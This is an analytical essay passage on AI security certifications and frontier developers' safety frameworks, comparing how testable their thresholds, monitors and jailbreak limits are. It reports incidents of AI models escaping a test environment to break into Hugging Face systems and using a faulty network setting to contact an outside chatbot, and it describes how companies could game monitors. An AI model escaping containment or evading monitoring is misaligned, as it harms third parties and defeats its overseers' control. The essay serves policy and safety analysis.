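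This is a true pass/fail criterion because HITRUST set it before the assessment and the applicant cannot change it. Independent assessors do the validation, and HITRUST then checks a sample of the AI requirements itself. HITRUST refuses the AI certificate if the company fails the underlying general security assessment, reasoning that an AI system cannot be secure if the systems it depends on are not.

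The weakness is in the averaging, because a company seeking ai1 could score 100 on 37 of the 44 requirements, zero on the other seven, and still average 84, which is above the pass mark. An attacker needs only one of those seven protections to be missing. HITRUST has separate rules for recording gaps and requiring corrective action, but the average alone would not stop the company.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) show in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* that an overall risk score can improve while the worst weakness remains. They object that AI security assessments often depend on the assessor's interpretation, and propose fixed rules for converting evidence about controls into a rating of how feasible each known attack is. They recalculated the ratings for five open-source AI projects as if some of the controls had been as strong as possible. In one project,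 the overall risk index fell from 324 to 266, but the rating for the most dangerous attacks did not change because the controls that would have stopped them were still missing.

HITRUST's scores also measure how fully a company has put its protections in place. If a tester breaks into the AI system, the score falls only if the assessor treats the break-in as evidence that a requirement was not met. But in a certification letter that IBM has published, HITRUST reserves the right to investigate and revoke the two-year certificate if the organisation suffers a data breach that it must legally report. This comes close to a test of outcome effectiveness, but it applies only after the harm has happened.

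| Catalogue | Names the evidence? | Names the test? | Names the threshold? | Names who decides? | Can a bad test result cost the certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 (247 controls) | Yes, in auditing guidelines | Partly: audit steps, with room for judgement | Some deadlines, such as yearly audits | The company itself at STAR Level 1 | Not at Level 1 |
| AIUC-1 (51 requirements) | Yes | Partly: subjects and frequency | No pass mark for tests | AIUC, after an accredited audit | Yes, at AIUC's discretion |
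| AISVS 1.0 (191 requirements) | Yes, in the wiki | Yes, in the wiki | Sometimes the company's own, as in C9.4.3 | Whoever commissions the check | No certificate |
| HITRUST AI (up to 44 requirements) | Yes | Partly: the assessor scores implementation | Yes: an average of 83 or 62 | HITRUST, after independent validation | Only if it lowers the score enough |

### Who earns money from the certificates

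AIUC has the most complicated interests. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that hold them. Applicants choose their auditor and which of their agents to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

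AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a reasonable argument, but according to Mindgard, a partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses. AIUC therefore has something to lose from a lax certificate, but less than if it paid the claims itself. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest and wrote that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for" an institution's own judgement.

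HITRUST also writes the requirements and issues the certificates, and companies must buy a report credit before they submit an AI assessment. A pass mark that few applicants could reach would hurt its sales. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit and gives its matrix away, but it benefits when companies adopt the matrix because it runs the registry and offers a professional certificate in AI safety with Northeastern University. OWASP publishes AISVS under a free licence, and the firms that test against the standard make the money. Some of the praise for AISVS comes from these firms. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard, a consultant for the assurance firm LRQA, recommends the standard to security chiefs as practical and testable.

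### The case for a modest certificate

The certificates still have value. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, argues that organisations without a standard are left to improvise, "usually poorly". A small company buying its first AI agent may not know to ask about transaction caps, and D003 ensures that somebody has asked. Few customers could do the checks that Sensiba, another AIUC-1 auditor, describes: auditors review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent also faces thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

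Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) argues that a public registry also spares vendors from answering the same questionnaire for every customer and gives buyers a common basis for comparing them. This holds even for self-assessments, since a vendor that publishes false answers takes a risk it could avoid by publishing none. The article also notes that the Alliance's older registry for cloud services survived several waves of regulation, which is evidence that companies found it useful but not that it made their services safer.

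Buyers may mistake a modest certificate for a demanding one and stop checking for themselves. Zeltser advises them to use an AIUC-1 report as evidence that someone tested the controls, then find out which agent, tools and model version the audit covered and ask for the latest quarterly results. A customer of the retailer's software supplier could also ask for the C002 records, which would show the 90 bad refunds, the severity rating and the name of the manager who approved the release. Those records might not exist without C002, but a customer who saw only the certificate would know nothing about them.

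## The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish their own policies for managing severe risks from them. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, cover risks such as help with biological weapons, large-scale hacking, or a model that escapes its developer's control. They also matter to businesses that use the models, such as a retailer that relies on its model developer's test results for an AIUC-1 certificate.

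At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Twelve of them have done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### How a capability triggers a safeguard

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer must have safeguards of a stated strength before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, OpenAI must also meet that standard during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

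On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, and with the right tools and access it can do this without a person guiding each step. Reaching the Critical level meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, and the framework's test for them is still whether they minimise the risk sufficiently.

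Risk managers have names for the two halves. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Each has a level attached. A complete commitment might read like this (the numbers are invented):

> If a model answers 60% of a fixed set of expert questions about growing dangerous viruses, the company may release it only after the safeguards have stopped at least 99 of 100 planned attacks by a professional team given 200 hours.

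The 60% is the level for the risk indicator, and 1 in 100 is the level for the control indicator. The company should also be able to explain why this pair of numbers keeps the danger below its risk tolerance, the most danger it is willing to accept.

This structure depends on the developer noticing when a model has crossed the first threshold. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even a very strict control indicator would not have helped, because the monitoring was off.

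### What SaferAI found in 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of these documents. The researchers scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scored 0% if the company did not mention it, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

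Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would score 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying its competitors, but the remaining 46 points are for things that no company had put fully in writing.

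Numerical thresholds for deployment safeguards, the measures that stop people misusing a released model, are a large part of what is missing. Stelling and colleagues looked for statements such as a limit of 1% on successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and no company scored above 10%. Companies scored higher for describing their safeguards in words. OpenAI scored 75% for describing three aims: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use, and restricting some capabilities to vetted users. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, and scored 10%.

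xAI is arguably an exception that the scores do not reflect. In its August 2025 framework, it made release conditional on a system answering fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning requests for dangerous help. A system that answered 8 of 100 would fail. The criterion is weak in other ways, because xAI chooses the queries and the figure doesn't depend on how hard anyone tries to get round the refusals. It is still a number that the company could miss.

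Thresholds for security against theft did better, and the clearest ones used an outside standard. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five security levels by the attacker each must withstand, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind linked these levels to its capability thresholds and gave its reasons. It scored 50% for numerical security thresholds and was one of only two companies to score above zero.

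A tester can use a RAND security level to decide which kind of attacker to imitate, whereas "strong security" gives no such guidance. But somebody still has to mount the attack and decide whether it succeeded. Google DeepMind also described the levels as recommendations. OpenAI, which expressed its security thresholds in words, scored lowest on them, at 10%, because it did not state what would count as sufficient.

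The frameworks contain more numbers about schedules, which are process requirements, than about results. Naver, a South Korean company, tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft does so at least every six months.

Companies were also fairly clear about who decides whether to develop or deploy a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for setting out how they make these decisions, their strongest area within decision-making. The decision-makers are usually the company's own executives. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

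Even a clear threshold may change. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer had already released an equally dangerous one without equivalent protection, so it might lower its requirements. That may be true of any one company, but if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

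### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company with excellent safeguards would score badly if its policy was only two pages long, and a company that wrote a good policy would score well even if it ignored it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

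A company also scores higher for having a threshold, whether or not the threshold is a good one. A developer could do well by setting a precise limit so high that a model would become dangerous long before reaching it. Researchers also had to judge whether a passage addressed a criterion "partially", worth 25%, or "moderately", worth 50%. Two researchers made the first assessments and two others checked them for consistency, but all four used the same rubric, which came from a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers had helped to write.

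SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, as the authors disclose. A company advised by the people who set the criteria would probably do well on them even without generous scoring, so G42's rank is weak evidence that its models are safer than those of the nine companies below it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index, which covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The July 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas, and Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. SaferAI and the Institute rank some companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, mainly because Meta committed more explicitly to modelling how harm could happen, while the Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead.

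The Institute's index is probably the better guide for a customer who wants to know how carefully a company behaves. SaferAI's scores are more useful for working out which commitments an outsider could hold the company to, and the main finding on that question seems solid. A reader who distrusts every individual score can still check the finding by looking for a maximum jailbreak rate in the 12 documents.

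### What changed in 2026

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, in which Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also added a public roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further changes to the capability thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

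One of the roadmap goals was more testable than most promises in this field. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. The method had to work on the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

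The goal had a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have lost. However, Anthropic judged which set of findings was "more substantial in aggregate", and the bounties it used for the comparison tested its biological weapons classifiers. The goal also measures how good Anthropic is at finding holes but doesn't limit how many may remain, so a company with the best testers in the world could still release a classifier with 40 known holes.

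Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a number in the "if" half doesn't remove judgement either. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model. But an outsider could not have confirmed the filing's claim by measuring anything that existed at the time.

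OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which, as Constantin notes, dates from December 2023. Two weeks later, it still used the framework's levels to classify Astra. At the end of September, it published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Requiring this documentation is only a process requirement until someone decides what would make the safety argument in it fail.

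The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, covers more kinds of risk than most and is the only one of the 12 to include all four of hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But its levels for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, are "exploratory", and it has no rule for accepting or rejecting those risks. The company also wrote that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary".

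xAI removed thresholds. Its draft framework included specific levels of capability, and the final version of August 2025 left them out. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's levels for hacking. If xAI had kept them, its framework would have required a response on the day it came into force.

### Thirty-five seconds and "sufficiently minimized"

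Control Room is a central system that tracks the jobs running models on OpenAI's research computers. In an unusually precise statement about a control, OpenAI's *Control Room* said in November 2026 that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

An outsider with access could test this in a day. The tester would pick 50 running jobs, order each one to stop at an unexpected moment, and measure how long it kept producing output. If any job were still producing text after 36 seconds, the statement would be false. The tester would not need to agree with OpenAI about what is safe. OpenAI also built the system to stop model output if Control Room goes down, and a tester could check that by switching Control Room off.

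OpenAI's framework promises to deploy a model only when its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. If a tester got past the safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts, OpenAI could argue that 3% is low, that the attacks took great skill, and that its monitoring would have caught the attackers afterwards. A critic could argue that even one success is too many for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Both would be using "sufficiently minimized" correctly.

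The precise statement is also much narrower, and the 35 seconds are counted from a late point in the process. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the background. On 20 September, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second stop would hardly have shortened the episode.

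A company needs to detect a problem, decide to act, and stop the model. OpenAI has given figures for the first and last steps. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses roughly 20% extra computing. The decision to act, which may have been the slowest step in September, has no time limit.

日本時事新聞 reports that the 35-second delay comes from the way OpenAI's system stores permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. OpenAI did not base the figure on an estimate of how much harm a model could do in that time. The same report mentions that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. In 35 seconds, that many agents would run for a combined total of about 97 hours, which may be harmless if they are doing mathematics but far too long if they are attacking a network.

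The figure is testable, though it isn't known to be adequate, while the phrase "sufficiently minimized" describes an adequate result that can't be tested for. A framework could use both by stating the broad aim in words and setting several measurable limits under it. The table compares the wording of six commitments and claims.

| Statement | Result that would show it to be false or broken | Who could judge |
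|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | Output after 36 seconds | Anyone with the logs |
| OpenAI: monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes | An alert after 31 minutes would miss the aim without breaking a promise | Anyone with the logs |
| xAI: fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | 5 or more answers to 100 queries | Anyone with the queries and the system |
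| Anthropic: internal testers match the bug bounty | More substantial findings from the bounty | Anthropic, which compares them |
| OpenAI: risks "sufficiently minimized" | None stated | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind: safeguards may change "if deemed necessary" | None | Google DeepMind |

### How the law uses these documents

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only harm to its reputation. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation,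 including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

The law lets each developer decide what its thresholds say. Suppose two companies each release a model whose filters stop 80% of attempts to get help with a nerve agent. In their frameworks, the first company promised to stop 95%, and the second promised "appropriate safeguards". The first has violated its framework and could face a fine, while the second may have done nothing unlawful. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

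Courts can enforce some vague terms. They routinely decide whether a driver or a surgeon took "reasonable care", usually by asking what a competent person would have done in their position. A court could judge "appropriate" safeguards the same way, but this test works best where a profession has established practices, and frontier developers have few. An attorney general trying to show that a jailbreak rate of 3% was inappropriate would struggle to find an accepted figure to compare it with, because hardly any developer has published one. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of SB 53 remains legally unclear.

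Whether a company can be held to a promise may also depend on which document contains it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guides its decisions, while its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets SB 53 and the European rules. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main policy. A company that broke a promise made only in its more ambitious document might argue that it had not violated the one the law covers.

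A second part of SB 53 could cover statements outside either document. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds. If Control Room really took ten minutes to stop a dangerous job, this is probably the rule that would apply. It is also easier to enforce against precise statements, because it is hard to prove that a company lied when it called its safeguards "appropriate".

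The European Union specifies more of what a framework must contain. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have duties under its AI Act, and can show that they comply by signing and following a Code of Practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories must write a framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and put it into practice. They must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable.

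That is close to requiring a key risk indicator. The Code is less specific about key control indicators. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate" and robust enough under attack, but sets no figure for either. Unlike a reader of the public documents, the AI Office can demand information from a developer, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore ask for the jailbreak rate instead of relying on the developer's description of its safeguards, but it still has to decide what rate is too high.

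### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments comes from an earlier set of eight that the White House persuaded leading companies to make in 2023. These covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised.

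The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, so the commitments were possible to meet. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this assessment means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But companies could publish the result of an independent test attack without revealing how the defences work. The wording of the companies' promise also made the assessment harder. They had promised to invest in cybersecurity, and a company could claim to have done so by hiring one more security engineer.

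The promise made in Seoul was easier to check. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so checking required no scoring guide. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the published frameworks, six of the companies that had made the promise still had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

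## Why framework writers leave the test out

Framework writers could make more promises that are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a document by a certain date. A few have explained why they don't, as NIST did for the test scripts missing from its 2014 manual. For other frameworks, an outsider has to infer the reasons from the rules the writers work under and the disputes that follow. Six explanations are plausible, and some fit a government catalogue much better than a company's own policy.

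### One text for many organisations

NIST leaves the number of wrong passwords that locks an account as an "organisation-defined parameter", which each organisation sets for itself, because a single limit would not suit them all. A limit of three might suit a tax office, but in a hospital it could shut a nurse out of a patient's records during an emergency. A limit of ten might suit the hospital but be too lax for the tax office.

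The same problem affects regulation in general. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a uniform rule can be too strict where compliance costs more than it is worth, and too lenient where stricter limits would be worth their cost.

These differences are a good reason to leave out the number but not the test. Food safety regulators faced the same variety among food companies and still required both a number and a test. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996, each plant finds the points in its process where it can control a hazard. For each point, it must write down a limit, how and how often it will check that limit, and what it will do if the limit is breached.

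For example, a plant that cooks chicken might write a plan that requires every batch to reach 74°C, a worker to measure the temperature every 30 minutes, and the plant to hold back any batch that falls short. A sausage factory would write a different plan. The government sets neither plant's temperature, but inspectors can read each plan, check the records and take samples. A plant also breaks the rules if it ships contaminated food, even if its plan looks good.

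The need to suit many kinds of organization is a weaker excuse for frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework only for itself, so it did not need to leave "sufficiently minimized" undefined to suit a hospital or a tax office.

### The ISO rule

International standards bodies deliberately separate requirements from conformity assessment, which means checking that somebody has met them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, have a drafting rule called the neutrality principle. ISO's 2016 guide *Conformity assessment for standards writers* explains that a manufacturer, a buyer and an independent body must all be able to use the same standard. A document that sets requirements may therefore include only the assessment details needed for repeatable results.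 A committee that wants to add more must get approval first and put the additions in a separate document or a separable part.

The rule has practical advantages. If a standard for bicycle helmets allowed only certified laboratories to carry out the drop test, a small manufacturer could not use the standard to check its own prototypes. A government might also want to adopt the safety requirements without accepting a particular certification scheme.

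ISO and IEC still call for this separation. The first principle in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting standards and similar documents, is "separation of types of provisions". The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), names three types: requirements, methods such as tests, and rules for running an assessment scheme. Consistent with this, ISO and IEC put the requirements for AI management in ISO/IEC 42001 and those for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006.

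The rule still allows a committee to write a test. ISO tells committees that they can write test methods covering "the process and thresholds of testing", as long as they don't say who should carry out the tests. It also passes on advice to express requirements as results, with limiting values where relevant, and to state acceptance and rejection limits for each test method. A committee that wrote "the monitor must flag 95% of the planted examples" would be following this advice.

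The neutrality principle can explain why an international standard doesn't name who decides, but not why it lacks a threshold. ISO/IEC 42001 probably lacks one because it covers an organisation's management system, and a limit on a model's error rate would belong in a standard for models. The principle is also mandatory only for ISO and IEC committees, so NIST, OWASP and AI developers can specify any tests they choose.

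### Controls that nobody knows how to measure

A threshold is useful only if what's being measured is related to the harm. A company could promise that its model will score below 20% on a test of biological knowledge, but the promise has little value if the score doesn't predict whether the model would help someone build a weapon. For many AI controls, nobody has established such a relationship.

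*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is a common substitute. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that red-teaming results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, which may not match those of a real attacker. Testers also cannot try every possible input, so a model that passes may still be unsafe.

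Delays in learning outcomes make the problem worse. A bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent days or weeks later, when a customer complains. Until then, it can only watch indirect signs, such as a change in the kinds of payment it receives. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested such signs on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The signs revealed a problem every time the transactions began to look different, but never when the transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. Skilled fraudsters try to create the
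 second situation.

A developer has a harder time than the bank finding out whether its safeguards work against biological attacks. It may wait years for an outcome, or never learn that an attacker used its model.

This is a strong reason for caution about the most severe risks, but many of the controls in frameworks are easy to measure. OpenAI can time how long Control Room takes to stop a job. A company can count the people with access to its model weights, or the planted examples its monitor misses. These figures can show that a particular control isn't working, even though they don't show that a model is safe.

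The measure doesn't have to be perfect. The chicken plant measures temperature, although the aim is to control bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer consider rules based on results workable if regulators can cheaply measure the outcome or something closely correlated with it. Microbiologists know roughly how heat affects bacteria, but AI researchers know much less about how a jailbreak rate relates to deaths. They are unlikely to find out if companies never have to measure the rate, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence.

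### Stale numbers, gaming and help for attackers

Even a good threshold can stop being useful. A limit on typed requests for dangerous information is little help in judging an agent that can break into a network without anyone asking it to. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds that determine which developers or models a policy covers. They advise governments to plan for replacing the measure a threshold uses, as well as updating the number. A standards committee that takes three years to revise a document would struggle to do this.

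Companies can also game a published test. If a developer knows which 400 examples of misuse an assessor will plant, it can train its monitor to recognise those 400, which would raise the monitor's score without improving its ability to catch real misuse.

Companies can also game the choice of threshold. Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Without a clear justification for such figures, a company could argue for a higher death-toll threshold so that its system fell into a lower risk category and needed weaker safeguards.

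The third danger is that attackers read the framework. If a company announces that it investigates any account sending more than 1,000 queries an hour, an attacker will send 990 to avoid investigation.

These are good arguments for keeping some details secret, but they don't justify having no pass mark. If a framework publishes a setting inside the control, such as the figure of 1,000 queries, attackers can learn how to avoid detection. They gain much less from knowing that the control must catch 95% of planted attacks, because that is a test of the control and not one of its settings. An assessor could keep the planted examples secret and replace them for each test, just as examiners publish the pass mark for an exam but keep the questions secret until the day.

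Leaving out the threshold doesn't prevent gaming. A company that has promised "appropriate" safeguards doesn't need to train its monitor on the test, because it can call any result appropriate. Outdated thresholds are a more serious problem than gaming, since they can lead companies to spend money on the wrong danger. A framework could reduce this problem by giving each threshold an expiry date, though this would make more work for its writers.

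### Drafting by consensus

Imagine nine companies drafting a standard for misuse monitors. Someone proposes that a monitor must catch 95% of planted examples of misuse. Four of the companies know that theirs catch about 80%, so they ask for "a high proportion" instead. The other five want to finish the standard and keep everyone involved, so they agree. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the standard no longer includes a test with a clear pass mark.

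The explanation that committee members oppose thresholds they would fail is easy to believe but has the least evidence behind it. The vague wording of many standards is consistent with it, but could equally come from the difficulty of measuring anything. Confirming it would require successive drafts of an AI standard showing that a committee removed a threshold, and evidence that the members who objected would have failed it.

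ISO's voting rules also weaken the simplest version of this explanation, in which any participant can remove whatever it dislikes. A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national member bodies that vote, so if 40 vote, it takes 11 to block it. A single company therefore has no veto, but a fairly small group of countries does. A committee may also soften the text long before the vote to avoid a fight.

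Some participants may want a test that their rivals would fail. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to tighten an AI safety law that the company had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. A company with the best monitor has a similar reason to ask for a pass mark of 95%.

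OpenAI and Anthropic could each have set numerical limits on successful jailbreaks in their own frameworks without a competitor's agreement, but neither had set a clear one when SaferAI assessed the frameworks in 2025.

### Fines for breaking a promise

California's SB 53 punishes developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less even if their safeguards are good. Suppose a company's filters stop 97% of attacks on average, but the rate varies by a few points from month to month. If the company promises 95% in its framework, it will sometimes break that promise, so its lawyers might suggest promising 85%, or just "robust filters".

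A dispute in February 2026 shows how useful vagueness can be. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group argued that a model at this level needed special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

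OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

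OpenAI then had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. With no definitive test, it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If the framework had defined long-range autonomy as, for example, finishing half of a fixed set of ten-hour tasks without help, the two sides could have checked the result. Instead, they disagreed about what the rule meant and whether the model met its condition. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

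The episode shows that ambiguity helped OpenAI defend itself, but not that OpenAI wrote an ambiguous rule for that purpose. The version of the Preparedness Framework then in force dated from April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, and other developers also wrote vague frameworks before anyone could fine them. Fear of the law's penalties is therefore unlikely to have caused the vagueness, though it could discourage companies from fixing it.

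Vague statements, which a cautious lawyer might prefer to numbers, carry legal risks of their own. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with repeated assurances about "appropriate safeguards", including robust monitoring and secure test environments.

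A court has yet to decide whether the assurances were misleading. If the state wins, companies will have less reason to think general language protects them. They might make precise claims they can prove, or say less about safety.

Lawmakers can also remove the penalty. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it. But Coglianese and Lazer note that the firms don't have to follow their plans, which remain confidential. A factory manager can therefore set an ambitious target without fear of a fine, but nobody outside can hold the factory to it.

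### The case for regulating management

The Massachusetts law and HACCP are both examples of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. A government can intervene at three stages of a company's work. It can require particular equipment or methods, such as a certain filter on a chimney. It can require a result, such as keeping smoke below a maximum amount. Or it can require the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, which is the management-based approach. Most AI frameworks resemble this last approach, although many are voluntary.

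Coglianese and Lazer argue that the approach is most justified when the government finds it hard or expensive to measure results and no single method suits all the regulated companies, because they differ from one another or their technology keeps changing.

Frontier AI largely meets the first condition for catastrophic risks, because a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to happen and has few reliable substitute measures. It doesn't meet that condition for simpler matters, such as how quickly a company can stop a model. On the second condition, the leading developers are few and build broadly similar systems, which would favour common rules. But their technology changes so quickly that a method a regulator chose this year might be useless the next. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, that is enough to make it hard to regulate the industry by prescribing which technology companies must use.

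The best case for leaving tests out of frameworks is that developers know more about their models than any regulator or standards committee, and may find better methods if they are free to choose their own. People may also follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. A fixed test could also do harm by drawing attention away from dangers its writers did not foresee.

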